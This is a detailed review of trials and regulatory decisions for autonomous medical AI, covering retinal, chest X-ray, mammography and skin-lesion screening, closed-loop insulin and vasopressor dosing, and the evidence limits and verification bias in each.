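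To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The researchers also set higher targets of 85% and 82.5%, which they had discussed with the FDA. IDx-DR achieved a sensitivity of 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and a specificity of 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). Both results met the criteria for success, but the interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the true sensitivity could be slightly under the higher target.

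The raw counts cover the 852 participants whom the reading centre could grade.

| AI's result | More than mild disease | No or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 173 | 65 |
| Disease not detected | 25 | 556 |
| Images unreadable | 10 | 23 |
| Total | 208 | 644 |

The published sensitivity leaves out patients whose images were unreadable. If the ten of them with disease count as missed, sensitivity falls to 83%. If the clinic refers everyone with unreadable images, it sends 88% of the people with disease to a specialist, but also 23 more people who don't need to go.

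Another 40 participants had no reading-centre grade. Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results assuming the AI was wrong about all 40. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, which was still high enough to pass. Few AI studies that had lost track of many patients could pass the same test.

The trial enrolled participants consecutively, except that partway through it also recruited people with poorly controlled blood sugar to get enough cases of retinopathy. About 32% of these extra participants had more than mild disease, against 19% of the others. The researchers had planned for this and corrected the specificity, which was 89.5% before the correction, but not the sensitivity. Sicker patients may have more obvious disease, so the extra recruits could have made the AI look slightly better at finding it.

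Most of the 25 patients the AI missed had less advanced disease. It flagged 37 of the 38 people (97%) whose photographs showed sight-threatening retinopathy. The researchers also scanned each retina with optical coherence tomography, which measures retinal thickness, and found swelling at the centre in 19 people. The expert readers had seen this swelling in the photographs of only six of them. The AI flagged 16 of the 19, perhaps in some cases because of other damage. When the reference standard included the scans, the AI caught 47 of 51 sight-threatening cases (92%).

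An almost identical version of IDx-DR had scored 97% on a laboratory collection of images. Abràmoff and colleagues say the score fell to 87% mainly because the trial used a tougher reference standard, novice photographers and less selected patients. All three made the trial closer to real conditions than the laboratory test, so 87% is the better guide to performance in a clinic.

IDx-DR also checks only for diabetic retinopathy, while an eye specialist would look at the whole eye. The AI did not flag six of the 11 participants with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of the 26 with deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration. These were not errors, because the system was not designed to find either disease. But a patient who gets a negative result may assume that the whole eye is healthy.

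The authorisation was the FDA's first for an autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. It covers adults aged 22 or older with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, the same group the trial enrolled. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found between 33% and 73% of such disease. Those doctors saw different patients, so the comparison is indirect. The stronger argument for the system is that fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations, so many would otherwise get none.

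### What later use has added

IDx-DR is now called LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports the manufacturer's claim that more than 1,000 clinics have it. That figure is evidence that clinics will adopt an autonomous system, but it doesn't measure how often the system is right.

In ACCESS, a later randomised trial, autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye screening to 100%, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. Screening only protects sight if patients with a positive result then see a specialist, so the next step is to measure how many of them do.

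The company has since developed a cheaper system that uses a handheld camera instead of the original one, which stands in a clinic. The new camera takes one picture of each eye instead of two, with less contrast and less of the retina in view. The earlier results might not apply to it, so the developers ran a new preregistered study at eight primary care sites in 2023, which *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes. Competing products have gone through similar trials. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three prospective studies of a system called AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients in total and expert readers as the reference standard.

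### ChestLink and normal chest X-rays

A retinal AI system indicates whether each patient should see a specialist or can go home. Some newer systems report only the images they classify as normal with high confidence, and leave the rest to radiologists. Developers set these systems to be extremely sensitive to abnormalities, even though this sends many normal images to radiologists.

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, was the first AI system to report chest X-rays on its own. It received a Class IIb CE mark in March 2022. Three studies compare its decisions with those of radiologists or other clinicians.

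| Where | X-rays | Correctly cleared, share of all X-rays | Correctly cleared, share of normal X-rays | Cleared despite an abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 9,579 | 17.7% | 36.4% | 9 |
| Denmark | 1,529 | 7.8% | 28.0% | 10 |
| United Kingdom | 82,761 | 11.9% | 26.5% | 426, going by the original reports |

The figures in the last column depend heavily on who decides what counts as abnormal. The Finnish study, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Detect Chest X-rays with No Significant Findings* (Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues, 2022), ran ChestLink on stored X-rays from primary care in Oulu. ChestLink cleared 1,701. The original radiologists had reported an abnormality on 156 of these, but two other radiologists reviewed the 156 and decided that 147 showed nothing significant. Of the remaining nine, four had a slightly enlarged heart, four had slight clouding in the lung and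 one had a little fluid around it. ChestLink's error rate among the X-rays it cleared was therefore 9% according to the original reports and 0.5% according to the review.

The second reading is probably closer to what matters for patients, since many of the 147 had old rib fractures or minor scarring. But it could only change results in the AI's favour. When ChestLink and the original report both classified an X-ray as normal, the team checked the report's wording and generally did not look at the image again, so a tumour missed by both would count as a correct clearance. The researchers had no CT scans or later records that could reveal such a tumour. One researcher worked for Oxipit, which also supplied the software that sorted the radiologists' reports.

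*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, the Danish study by Plesner, Müller and colleagues, had a stronger reference standard. Two chest radiologists graded the X-rays without seeing the AI's results, and a third settled disagreements, AuntMinnie reports. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%, compared with 72.3% for the hospitals' own reports. ChestLink missed one critical case, a faint sign of pneumonia, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. Two of the study's authors had financial ties to the device industry, according to Physician's Weekly (2023).

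The low figure for the hospital reports needs careful interpretation. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that researchers have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray, and that one study counted long-standing changes and anatomical variations as abnormal. Under that definition, a radiologist who left a harmless old scar out of a report would be counted as missing an abnormality. The gap was much smaller for critical findings, with 99.8% for ChestLink and 93.5% for the reports.

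The UK figures, from AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, compare the AI with what clinicians had written at the time, so some of the 426 disagreements will be the clinicians' errors and some the AI's.

ChestLink saves less work than its sensitivity might suggest. In Denmark, fewer than a third of the X-rays were normal, so it removed only about one in 13 from the radiologists' workload. It saves more work among healthy people. Oxipit says that ChestLink reports 26% of X-rays by itself at a clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, that checks workers and drivers (*ChestLink benefits in preventive health check automation*). The company also gives a sensitivity of 99.9% there, but does not explain in that account how anyone checked the cleared X-rays.

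A hospital can clear more images if it tolerates more misses. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out 'unremarkable' chest x-rays?* describes a later study in which Plesner and colleagues compared three thresholds for an AI tool. The tool cleared 24.5% of unremarkable X-rays while missing 0.1% of the others, 47.1% while missing 1%, and 52.7% while missing 2%. Going from 1% to 2% is not worthwhile, because it doubles the misses to clear about six percentage points more of the unremarkable X-rays. Plesner also warned that the AI's mistakes were, on average, potentially more serious than the radiologists', probably because radiologists know why the patient came in.

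A patient's history and symptoms matter even when the AI reads the image correctly. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan despite a normal X-ray. A radiologist who reads the request can recommend the scan, but software that receives only the image lacks the information needed to do so.

ChestLink could not report alone in the United Kingdom. Nash and colleagues explain that the rules on medical radiation there require a human to sign each report. They also cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI.

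### Vara and normal mammograms

On September 2, 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced the first CE certificate for AI that reports screening mammograms without a radiologist. It is in Class IIb, like ChestLink's. The AI may report examinations it classifies as clearly normal, but at least one radiologist must read each of the others. The certificate covers only organised screening, so a woman who has found a lump still needs a radiologist (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*).

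AI that reports on its own is attractive because European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, and Vara says about 97% are normal. But Constantin points out that the company's main study tested a different way of using the AI.

That study, PRAIM, included 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists chose, case by case, whether to use Vara's software (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The software marked some examinations as normal in the radiologist's list. Its "safety net" warned radiologists when they had judged an examination normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious. Two radiologists still read every mammogram.

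After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and they recalled slightly fewer women for more tests when using the AI. The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 10% for cancer detection, equivalent to about six fewer cancers found per 10,000 women. The detection rate with the AI was well above that limit and statistically superior to the rate without it.

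The examinations that the AI marked as normal matter most for autonomous use. The AI marked 262,055 examinations as normal, 56.7% of the total. Radiologists found 45 cancers among them, or 1.6% of the 2,881 cancers that screening detected. A Norwegian study found a similar trade-off. Clearing 55.4% of examinations would have missed 2.2% of the cancers found at screening, and clearing 70.8% would have missed 3.1% (*AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*).

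Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations that the AI marked as normal. Cancer detection in the AI group would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and 15% fewer women would have been recalled. This calculation is the closest PRAIM comes to testing the certified use, but the researchers call the scenario fictitious.

The higher detection rate in that scenario comes from the safety net, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and not from letting the AI report alone. A programme could keep the safety net while radiologists still read every examination. Compared with that option, autonomous reporting finds slightly fewer cancers but saves a lot of work. The calculation also assumes that the remaining examinations went through PRAIM's usual double reading, whereas the certificate requires only one radiologist. PRAIM did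 not test autonomous reporting with a single radiologist reading the remaining examinations.

The number 45 may also be too low. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations marked as normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the control group they found 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. Radiologists who saw the "normal" label may have looked less carefully. Their median reading time for these examinations was 16 seconds, against 30 seconds for examinations without a label. Chance could also explain much of the gap in detection rates, as could differences between the radiologists who used the software and those who did not.

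PRAIM departed from the rules of a confirmatory trial in other ways. Vara updated its software ten times during the study, including three changes to the AI models. Some radiologists used the AI viewer for examinations marked as normal and switched to other software for the rest, which made the two groups so different that the researchers had to replace their planned analysis. MedTech Dive reports that Vara paid for the study and employed some of the researchers. The study's size and its use of ordinary clinics partly compensate for these weaknesses, but it is better evidence about AI-supported reading than about AI alone.

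Vara says the certification depended on a monitoring system called ATMON, which returns a site to full radiologist reading if its equipment, cancer detection rate or recall rate moves outside set limits. Such a system can detect a faulty machine or a sudden change in the AI's behaviour. Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt autonomous reporting immediately, and national screening guidelines will have to permit it first.

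### Verification bias and 10,000 mammograms

Verification bias arises when the AI's result determines who gets the reference test. If a programme sends only flagged women for further examination, it finds out which of them have the disease but learns almost nothing about the women the AI cleared.

PRAIM's figures make it possible to estimate how many cancers this could hide. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 62 have a cancer that the radiologists would find, which was the overall rate in the study. The number that the AI clears by mistake is then:

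missed cancers = 10,000 × 0.0062 × (1 − sensitivity)

More than 250,000 women a month attend German screening sites that use Vara's software, so the table also shows what the total would be if all of those sites let the software report alone.

| AI's sensitivity for these cancers | Missed per 10,000 women | Missed per 250,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| 98.4%, as in PRAIM | 1.0 | 25 |
| 97.8%, as in Norway | 1.4 | 34 |
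| 95% | 3.1 | 78 |
| 90% | 6.2 | 155 |

A programme might reasonably accept one missed cancer in 10,000 women to give radiologists more time for difficult cases. But it could not tell from its own records whether its AI matched the first row or the last. At a sensitivity of 90%, the AI would clear about six women with cancer and flag 56. If radiologists found all 56, the records would show that the AI had flagged every known cancer, an apparent sensitivity of 100%. The cancer detection rate would fall from 6.2 to 5.6 per 1,000, but an ordinary site would need many months of data to distinguish that fall from chance.

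The table also leaves out cancers that radiologists would have missed. In MASAI's control group, about 18 women in 10,000 had an interval cancer. If the AI had cleared half of these women, it would have missed ten of 80 cancers in total, and its sensitivity would be 87.5% instead of 98.4%. Nine of those ten women would be no worse off than under the old system, because two radiologists would also have missed their cancers. The one extra miss is therefore the right figure for deciding whether to remove the radiologist, but all ten matter for deciding what to tell women about a clear result.

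Measured sensitivity can depend heavily on how long researchers follow patients. A study of Google's mammography AI used 115,973 stored mammograms from the National Health Service and followed the women for 39 months. When cancers that appeared during that time were counted, the AI had a sensitivity of 54.1% and the first radiologist 43.7% (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). Many of those cancers may have been invisible or absent at screening, so the low figures are not evidence of careless reading.

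The same researchers then ran the AI silently at 12 sites and had to reset its threshold because the new mammograms differed from the stored ones.

Counting PRAIM's interval cancers will take two to three years, and Vara changed its AI models three times in less than two years. By the time follow-up shows how many cancers a version missed, Vara will probably have replaced it. Nash and colleagues propose a faster check, in which radiologists read a random sample of the images the AI has cleared.

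### DERM and NICE's time-limited recommendation

Another way to handle missing evidence is to permit use for a fixed period and require hospitals to collect the data. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and devices, did this in 2025 for DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics. DERM analyses magnified photographs of moles and other skin lesions from patients whom a GP has urgently referred for suspected skin cancer. When it works autonomously, a patient whose lesion it classifies as harmless can leave the urgent pathway without a dermatologist looking at the photograph. The UK rule that stops ChestLink from reporting alone does not apply to DERM, because photographs involve no radiation.

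NICE recommended using DERM for three years while the NHS gathers more evidence. The open questions include how it compares with dermatologists who review the same photographs remotely, and how well it works on black and brown skin, for which there was little data.

The time limit gives NICE a date to reconsider, which an ordinary device clearance lacks, but it does not remove verification bias. Dermatologists rarely biopsy a lesion that looks harmless, so a melanoma that DERM clears may be found only when it grows and the patient returns, possibly to a different hospital. Three years is long enough to find many of these cases if the NHS links discharged patients' records to the national cancer registry. Without that link, the hospitals will not know how many of the people DERM sent home had cancer.

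## Trials of AI that adjusts treatment in a closed loop

A closed-loop system may make hundreds of decisions a day about the same patient, so researchers judge it by how the patient does over days or months. Insulin delivery has the longest record of closed-loop trials. Most systems in these trials use fixed formulas written by engineers. Researchers have so far tested models that learn their dosing from data only in small or closely supervised studies.

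### One turn of the loop

An automated insulin delivery system, also called an artificial pancreas, consists of a glucose sensor under the skin, an insulin pump and software that connects them. The sensor sends a reading every few minutes. The software estimates the patient's state, including whether glucose is rising or falling and how much earlier insulin has yet to act. It then calculates a dose, and the pump delivers it. The next reading reflects that dose together with earlier doses, food and exercise.

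The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that adjust treatment in a closed loop, including ventilators and anaesthesia machines. It describes faults that can occur at each step of the loop and ways to limit the harm.

| Step | What can go wrong | What the device can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | Noise, gradual drift, a lag behind the true value | Switch to a backup sensor or stop automatic dosing |
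| Estimate of the patient's state | An unexpected meal, another drug, a change in sensitivity to treatment | Ask the user for missing information before starting or resuming |
| Dose decision | Overcorrection, so that the patient swings from too high to too low | Cap the dose, the running total and the rate of change |
| Delivery | A blocked tube, or a pump that delivers the wrong amount | Sound an alarm and let the user take over |
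| Connection | The sensor or pump stops communicating | Continue at a pre-set rate and alert the user |

A device's fallback mode is the state it enters when a fault stops automatic control. For an insulin pump, this is usually the steady background rate that the patient used before automation. That rate can be unsafe if glucose is already falling when the sensor fails, because more insulin will push it lower. Stopping the pump is also unsafe, because a person with type 1 diabetes makes almost no insulin and can become dangerously ill within hours. Someone must therefore be able to respond, and at home this is often the patient, who may be asleep. The FDA tells manufacturers to allow for the responder's reaction time and training.

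### How delay makes doses accumulate

Insulin from a pump enters the blood slowly. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* gives absorption delays of 30 to 100 minutes. Suppose one unit lowers a patient's glucose by 30 mg/dL and, for simplicity, the full drop occurs exactly one hour after the dose. Without extra insulin, glucose would stay at 140 mg/dL. The controller has a target of 110 mg/dL, checks glucose every 20 minutes and does not account for the doses it has already given.

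| Minutes | Glucose reading (mg/dL) | Dose given (units) | Insulin still to act (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 140 | 1 | 2 |
| 40 | 140 | 1 | 3 |
| 60 | 110 | 0 | 2 |
| 80 | 80 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Each insulin dose would be correct if it were the only one. After an hour, glucose is on target and the controller stops dosing, but two more units of insulin have yet to act and nobody can remove them. Forty minutes later, the patient's glucose is 50 mg/dL, below the threshold of 54 that doctors use for clinically significant hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar).

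The usual remedy is to track "insulin on board", the insulin that the pump has delivered but that has not yet acted. At 20 minutes, a controller that does this calculates that the first unit will bring glucose down to 110, so it gives nothing more. The method depends on a good estimate of how fast insulin works in the patient. If insulin works more slowly than the software assumes, the controller will count a dose as finished too early and give another.

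### Simulated patients

Researchers would not find this fault in stored records, because the glucose readings reflect the doses staff gave, not the controller's. They need to test the controller on a patient whose glucose responds to its doses, and they usually start with a virtual patient.

The best-known virtual patients come from the UVA/Padova simulator, which the FDA accepts in place of animal tests for insulin controllers. Its equations describe how food and insulin change blood glucose, with different settings for each patient. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023, *In-silico evaluation of an artificial pancreas achieving automatic glycemic control*) retested a controller that had already performed well in the simulator. They added sensor and pump errors and large amounts of carbohydrate for 100 virtual patients, and found a high risk of hypoglycaemia. They then added an insulin-on-board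 calculation and made the controller's caution adjustable. With these changes, the virtual patients spent 86% of the time in the normal range, with a low risk of hypoglycaemia.

The simulation exposed a dangerous fault without hurting anyone, but a simulation can only include problems its builders thought of. A controller may also pass because it was built on the same mistaken assumptions about the body as the simulator. The FDA's guidance says developers will generally design a controller on one patient model and evaluate it on another, often more detailed one. It recommends checking each model's predictions against data its builders did not use. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the real pump and electronics to a virtual patient to see how the equipment behaves when, for example, a signal drops out.

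### From the clinic to the home

Developers of insulin systems have usually reduced supervision in steps. They began with short stays in a clinic, where staff checked participants' blood independently and could give sugar at once. Next, participants stayed in a hotel or camp, where they ate and exercised more normally with staff nearby. Home trials followed, sometimes with remote monitoring at first.

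*Fully closed-loop systems* describes a camp study of 16 adolescents with type 1 diabetes. Each participant used three versions of an open-source system for three days apiece, and with one version they did not tell the software about meals. The system controlled glucose 95% of the time, and participants' glucose was below 54 mg/dL for an average of 0.72% of the time. No serious adverse events occurred. The study tested whether the system was safe enough to study further, and it was too small and short to show which version was best.

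*Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* reports a home trial of 36 adults without remote monitoring. Each used an automated system for 12 days and a sensor and pump without automatic dosing for another 12. The researchers had made their earlier dosing algorithm less aggressive for safety. The main measure was time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. It was 69% with automation and 61% without it, while time below 70 mg/dL was 1.6% with automation and 3.5% without it. The automated system was running 90.2% of the time, so participants were without it for more than two hours a day on average. The results rightly include those hours, because patients will also have interruptions in ordinary use.

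The pivotal trial of Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ system followed 168 people with type 1 diabetes for six months, with 112 randomly assigned to Control-IQ and 56 to a sensor-augmented pump. The share of time that blood glucose was in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the control group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Health Data Management's *Artificial pancreas is effective for blood glucose control* reported the result when *The New England Journal of Medicine* published it.

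Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, in which a patient needs another person's help. This is reassuring, but the Control-IQ group contributed only 56 patient-years, and zero events in that time is compatible with a true rate of about five per 100 patients a year. One Control-IQ user developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, after the tubing that carries insulin into the body failed, a problem that calculating the right dose cannot fix.

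Control-IQ is a hybrid system, so the user still has to announce meals. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* describes an early plan for expanding what the software may do. At first, it could only suspend insulin when glucose was low. Later versions would act on predicted glucose, then adjust insulin between meals, and finally manage with little input from the user. This order was sensible because a device that can only withhold insulin for a short time cannot cause an overdose, so developers could gain experience with automation before allowing it to give more insulin.

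Meals are still the hardest part, because the sensor detects food only after glucose has started to rise, and the insulin then takes time to work. In *The CRUMB study* (July 2026), 20 children using either of two commercial systems ate breakfasts with 30 grams of carbohydrate. Both systems brought glucose back down after unannounced breakfasts, though one allowed a higher peak. Thirty grams is about two slices of bread, so a large dinner would be a harder test.

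New groups of patients also need their own trials. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Artificial pancreas improves blood glucose in children* describes a 13-week randomised trial in 102 young children aged two and up. In type 2 diabetes, the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) combined ten randomised trials with 786 participants. Automated delivery increased the time that blood glucose was in the normal range by about 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day.

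### The voice-based insulin trial

Many people with type 2 diabetes inject a long-acting "basal" insulin once a day. Finding the right dose takes repeated small changes, but patients may see a clinician only every three to six months. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a smart speaker could adjust the dose between visits.

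Researchers recruited 32 adults from four Stanford primary care clinics and randomly assigned half to use a smart speaker that adjusted their insulin dose and half to standard care for eight weeks. A clinician first set each speaker user's starting dose, target range for glucose before breakfast, and instructions for changing the dose. Once a day, the patient told the speaker their glucose reading and recent insulin use, and the software replied with the next dose. Each conversation took about two minutes. The software followed fixed rules based on professional guidelines, with separate instructions for very low or high glucose. The "AI" in the paper's title referred to the voice interface, which ran on Amazon's Alexa.

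This was a slow closed loop that included the patient, who took the reading and injected the insulin. It was autonomous within limits, since a clinician approved the rules but nobody had to approve each dose change. Clinicians could see the data in real time.

| Over eight weeks | Voice software | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the optimal dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Patients who reached their glucose goal | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
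| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Insulin doses taken, according to patients' logs | 82.9% | 50.2% |
| Average change in glucose before breakfast | Down 45.9 mg/dL | Up 23.0 mg/dL |
| Non-severe hypoglycaemia, episodes | 11 | 10 |
| Severe hypoglycaemia, episodes | 0 | 0 |

The software handled all 11 episodes of mild hypoglycaemia by lowering the dose. Clinicians adjusted the protocol once for four of the 16 speaker users, and one of these adjustments was a dose increase.

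Nayak and colleagues attribute the faster control mainly to frequent dose changes and patients' adherence to the protocol. The speaker group could change doses every few days, while the control group averaged 1.3 visits with a diabetes clinician in eight weeks. The trial is good evidence that frequent adjustment helps, and earlier studies in which patients adjusted their own insulin found the same. The trial does not show that a voice interface works better than a phone app or a nurse who calls twice a week.

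The safety comparison is weak. Patients reported nearly all the data themselves, and the control group kept less complete logs, so it may have had more than ten episodes of hypoglycaemia. Missing logs could also have made the control group look slower to reach its goal, although the researchers checked medical records to fill the gaps. Glucose got worse under standard care, which may have exaggerated the benefit. The team screened 330 people to enrol 32, all of whom spoke English and could use the equipment at home. A group of 16 is far too small to reliably reveal an error that seriously harms one patient in 100.

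### What the FDA cleared in UpDoc

The diabetes app UpDoc takes a similar approach. A language model conducts the conversation and a locked algorithm calculates the dose, according to *The FDA cleared its first patient-facing LLM*, by the law firm Steptoe. The app grew out of the Stanford trial, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*. McGuireWoods, another law firm, reports that the FDA cleared UpDoc on December 23, 2025, and that the company announced the clearance six months later, describing the app as the first medical software with patient-facing large language models.

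The clearance covers adults with type 2 diabetes who have a prescription for the app. A clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rules for changing the dose. According to FDA clearance documents (2025), the app can change the dose by at most 20% at a time unless the clinician sets a different limit. The app can lower the dose daily, but repeated reductions trigger a review by the clinician. If the patient reports a symptom that the protocol does not mention, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. Such a symptom is a hard stop, a finding that forces the AI to hand over the case regardless of its other conclusions.

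The fixed algorithm keeps the language model from inventing a dose, but the model could still pass on a wrong number. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the app records 150, the algorithm may correctly calculate a dose increase that the patient does not need. Testers therefore have to check the conversation and the calculation together, with different accents, background noise and patients who correct themselves mid-sentence.

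UpDoc's maker did no clinical testing for the clearance. It submitted software and cybersecurity tests, studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely, and a comparison of UpDoc with d-Nav, an insulin-dosing system already on the market. D-Nav increases the dose at most once a week, while clinicians using UpDoc can allow an increase every three to ten days, depending on the insulin. If glucose stayed high and the clinician had set a high enough maximum, a starting dose of 20 units raised by 20% every three days would reach about 72 units in three weeks, compared with about 35 with weekly increases. D-Nav's record therefore provides little evidence about how patients do on the faster schedule.

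The clearance also includes a predetermined change control plan, described in the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. The plan allows UpDoc to add languages, new insulins and doses based on the carbohydrate in a meal without a new submission. Every change must pass all the agreed tests and keep the dosing deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. The plan does not cover letting the language model choose doses.

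### Blood pressure and the FDA's guidance

In hospitals, closed loops can control a patient's blood pressure during and after surgery. If it falls too low, staff give a vasopressor, a drug such as norepinephrine that narrows the blood vessels, and usually adjust the infusion by hand. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* reports that staff typically take more than two minutes to respond to a drop in pressure and that patients on norepinephrine are outside their target range about half the time.

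Most automated systems use proportional–integral–derivative (PID) control, a fixed rule also used in heating and cruise control. It sets the dose based on how far blood pressure is from the target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. *Evaluation of Automated Vasopressor Administration Algorithms Using Lower-Limit Control for Intraoperative Hypotension* contrasts this with how anaesthetists often give the drug, only when pressure drops below a limit.

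*Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) reviewed six randomised trials with 215 patients in total. Patients on automated systems spent about 34 percentage points more time in their target range than those whose staff adjusted the drug by hand, and 18 points less time with low blood pressure. Low blood pressure can accompany kidney and heart damage, but the trials do not show that automation prevents such damage. The estimate for major adverse events with automation ranged from 85% fewer to more than three times as many. Several trials observed patients for only two to four hours.

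Good control can also hide a problem. If a patient is bleeding internally and the system keeps raising the dose to hold blood pressure steady, the pressure alarm that would otherwise have warned staff stays silent. The FDA's guidance mentions this hazard and recommends that a device show how much drug it is giving and warn users when it approaches its limits. A trial that measures only time in range would count this patient as a success until the drug could no longer compensate.

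The guidance also asks manufacturers to study how patients differ from one another and how each patient changes over time. It recommends logging doses, mode changes and staff interventions so investigators can work out what caused an injury. A manufacturer that automates a published dosing rule should look for differences between its device and the original study, because a rule that worked when nurses changed the dose once an hour may be unsafe if software applies it every minute.

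The guidance is not binding, and it gives no specific recommendations on clinical study design or machine learning. The agency does ask companies to describe how they trained a learned controller and to discuss their test plans with it.

### When a learned model sets the dose

With a fixed rule, an engineer can work out in advance what dose any set of readings will produce, and a doctor can judge whether the rule makes sense. A learned model gets its behaviour from data, so testers mostly have to run it to find out what it does. It may respond badly to patients unlike those in the data, and retraining can change its doses even where the old ones were good. In a closed loop, an unusual dose can also put the patient in a state that was rare in the training data, where the model's next dose is even less reliable.

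One way to reduce the risk is to train a neural network to imitate a controller that researchers have already tested. Fifteen adults took part in a University of Virginia trial of such a network, according to UVA School of Medicine's *Adding AI to artificial pancreas enhances efficiency, study finds*. They used both the network and the original controller in supervised hotel sessions, as MedPath's *Adaptive motif based control neural net insulin delivery* describes. Glucose was in range 86.1% of the time with the network and 87.5% with the original, and the network needed a sixth of the computation, according to *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*. Because it needs less computation, the network could run on a cheaper device.

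When a network imitates an existing algorithm, testers can also compare each of its doses with the original's. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) describes a test in which six adults used a smaller network for a week in ordinary life. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99% of the network's small doses were within about 0.03 units of the original algorithm's, and that the two never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. Without meal announcements, participants spent 67.7% of the time in range. A one-week test in six people can show that the system works, but it is too small to measure how often it fails.

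A closed-loop system can also use machine learning for just one part of the task. Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, used a neural network to recognise meals and recommend insulin for them. It detected 83.3% of meals, after an average of 25.9 minutes, and 16.6% of its detections were false. A missed meal leaves glucose high for a while, but a false detection is more dangerous because the patient may receive insulin for food they have not eaten.

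Reinforcement learning is a more ambitious approach, in which a model learns which series of doses leads to good results. Trial and error on patients would be dangerous, so developers train the model on records or simulators. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) lists how researchers have evaluated several such models. Some reached a clinical trial, including one for insulin and one for brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease, while others had only simulated trials or a comparison with past records. Some used data grouped into one-hour intervals, which can hide a brief, dangerous fall in glucose from the model and its testers. A table in *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* lists five learned systems, four of which had run only in simulation.

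In 2022, the insulin model went through a trial without a control group, in which clinicians could accept or reject each recommendation (*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*). A larger randomised trial of AI dosing for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes was already under way in Shanghai. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) assigned 149 patients at three hospitals to five days of insulin doses from either an AI or senior diabetes specialists. Patients' glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the AI and 73.6% with the specialists. The AI's result could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better, which met the non-inferiority criterion of being no more than 6 points worse. No patient in either group had severe hypoglycaemia.

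The specialists all had more than ten years' experience, so this was a much tougher comparison than the one in the voice trial. But physicians reviewed the AI's doses on their morning rounds and adopted 752 of 760. Without this review, the AI would also have given the eight doses they rejected. If those differed only slightly from what the physicians preferred, removing the review might have mattered little, but one large overdose among them would be a strong reason to keep it. The trial also excluded patients with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, whose insulin needs can be harder to predict.

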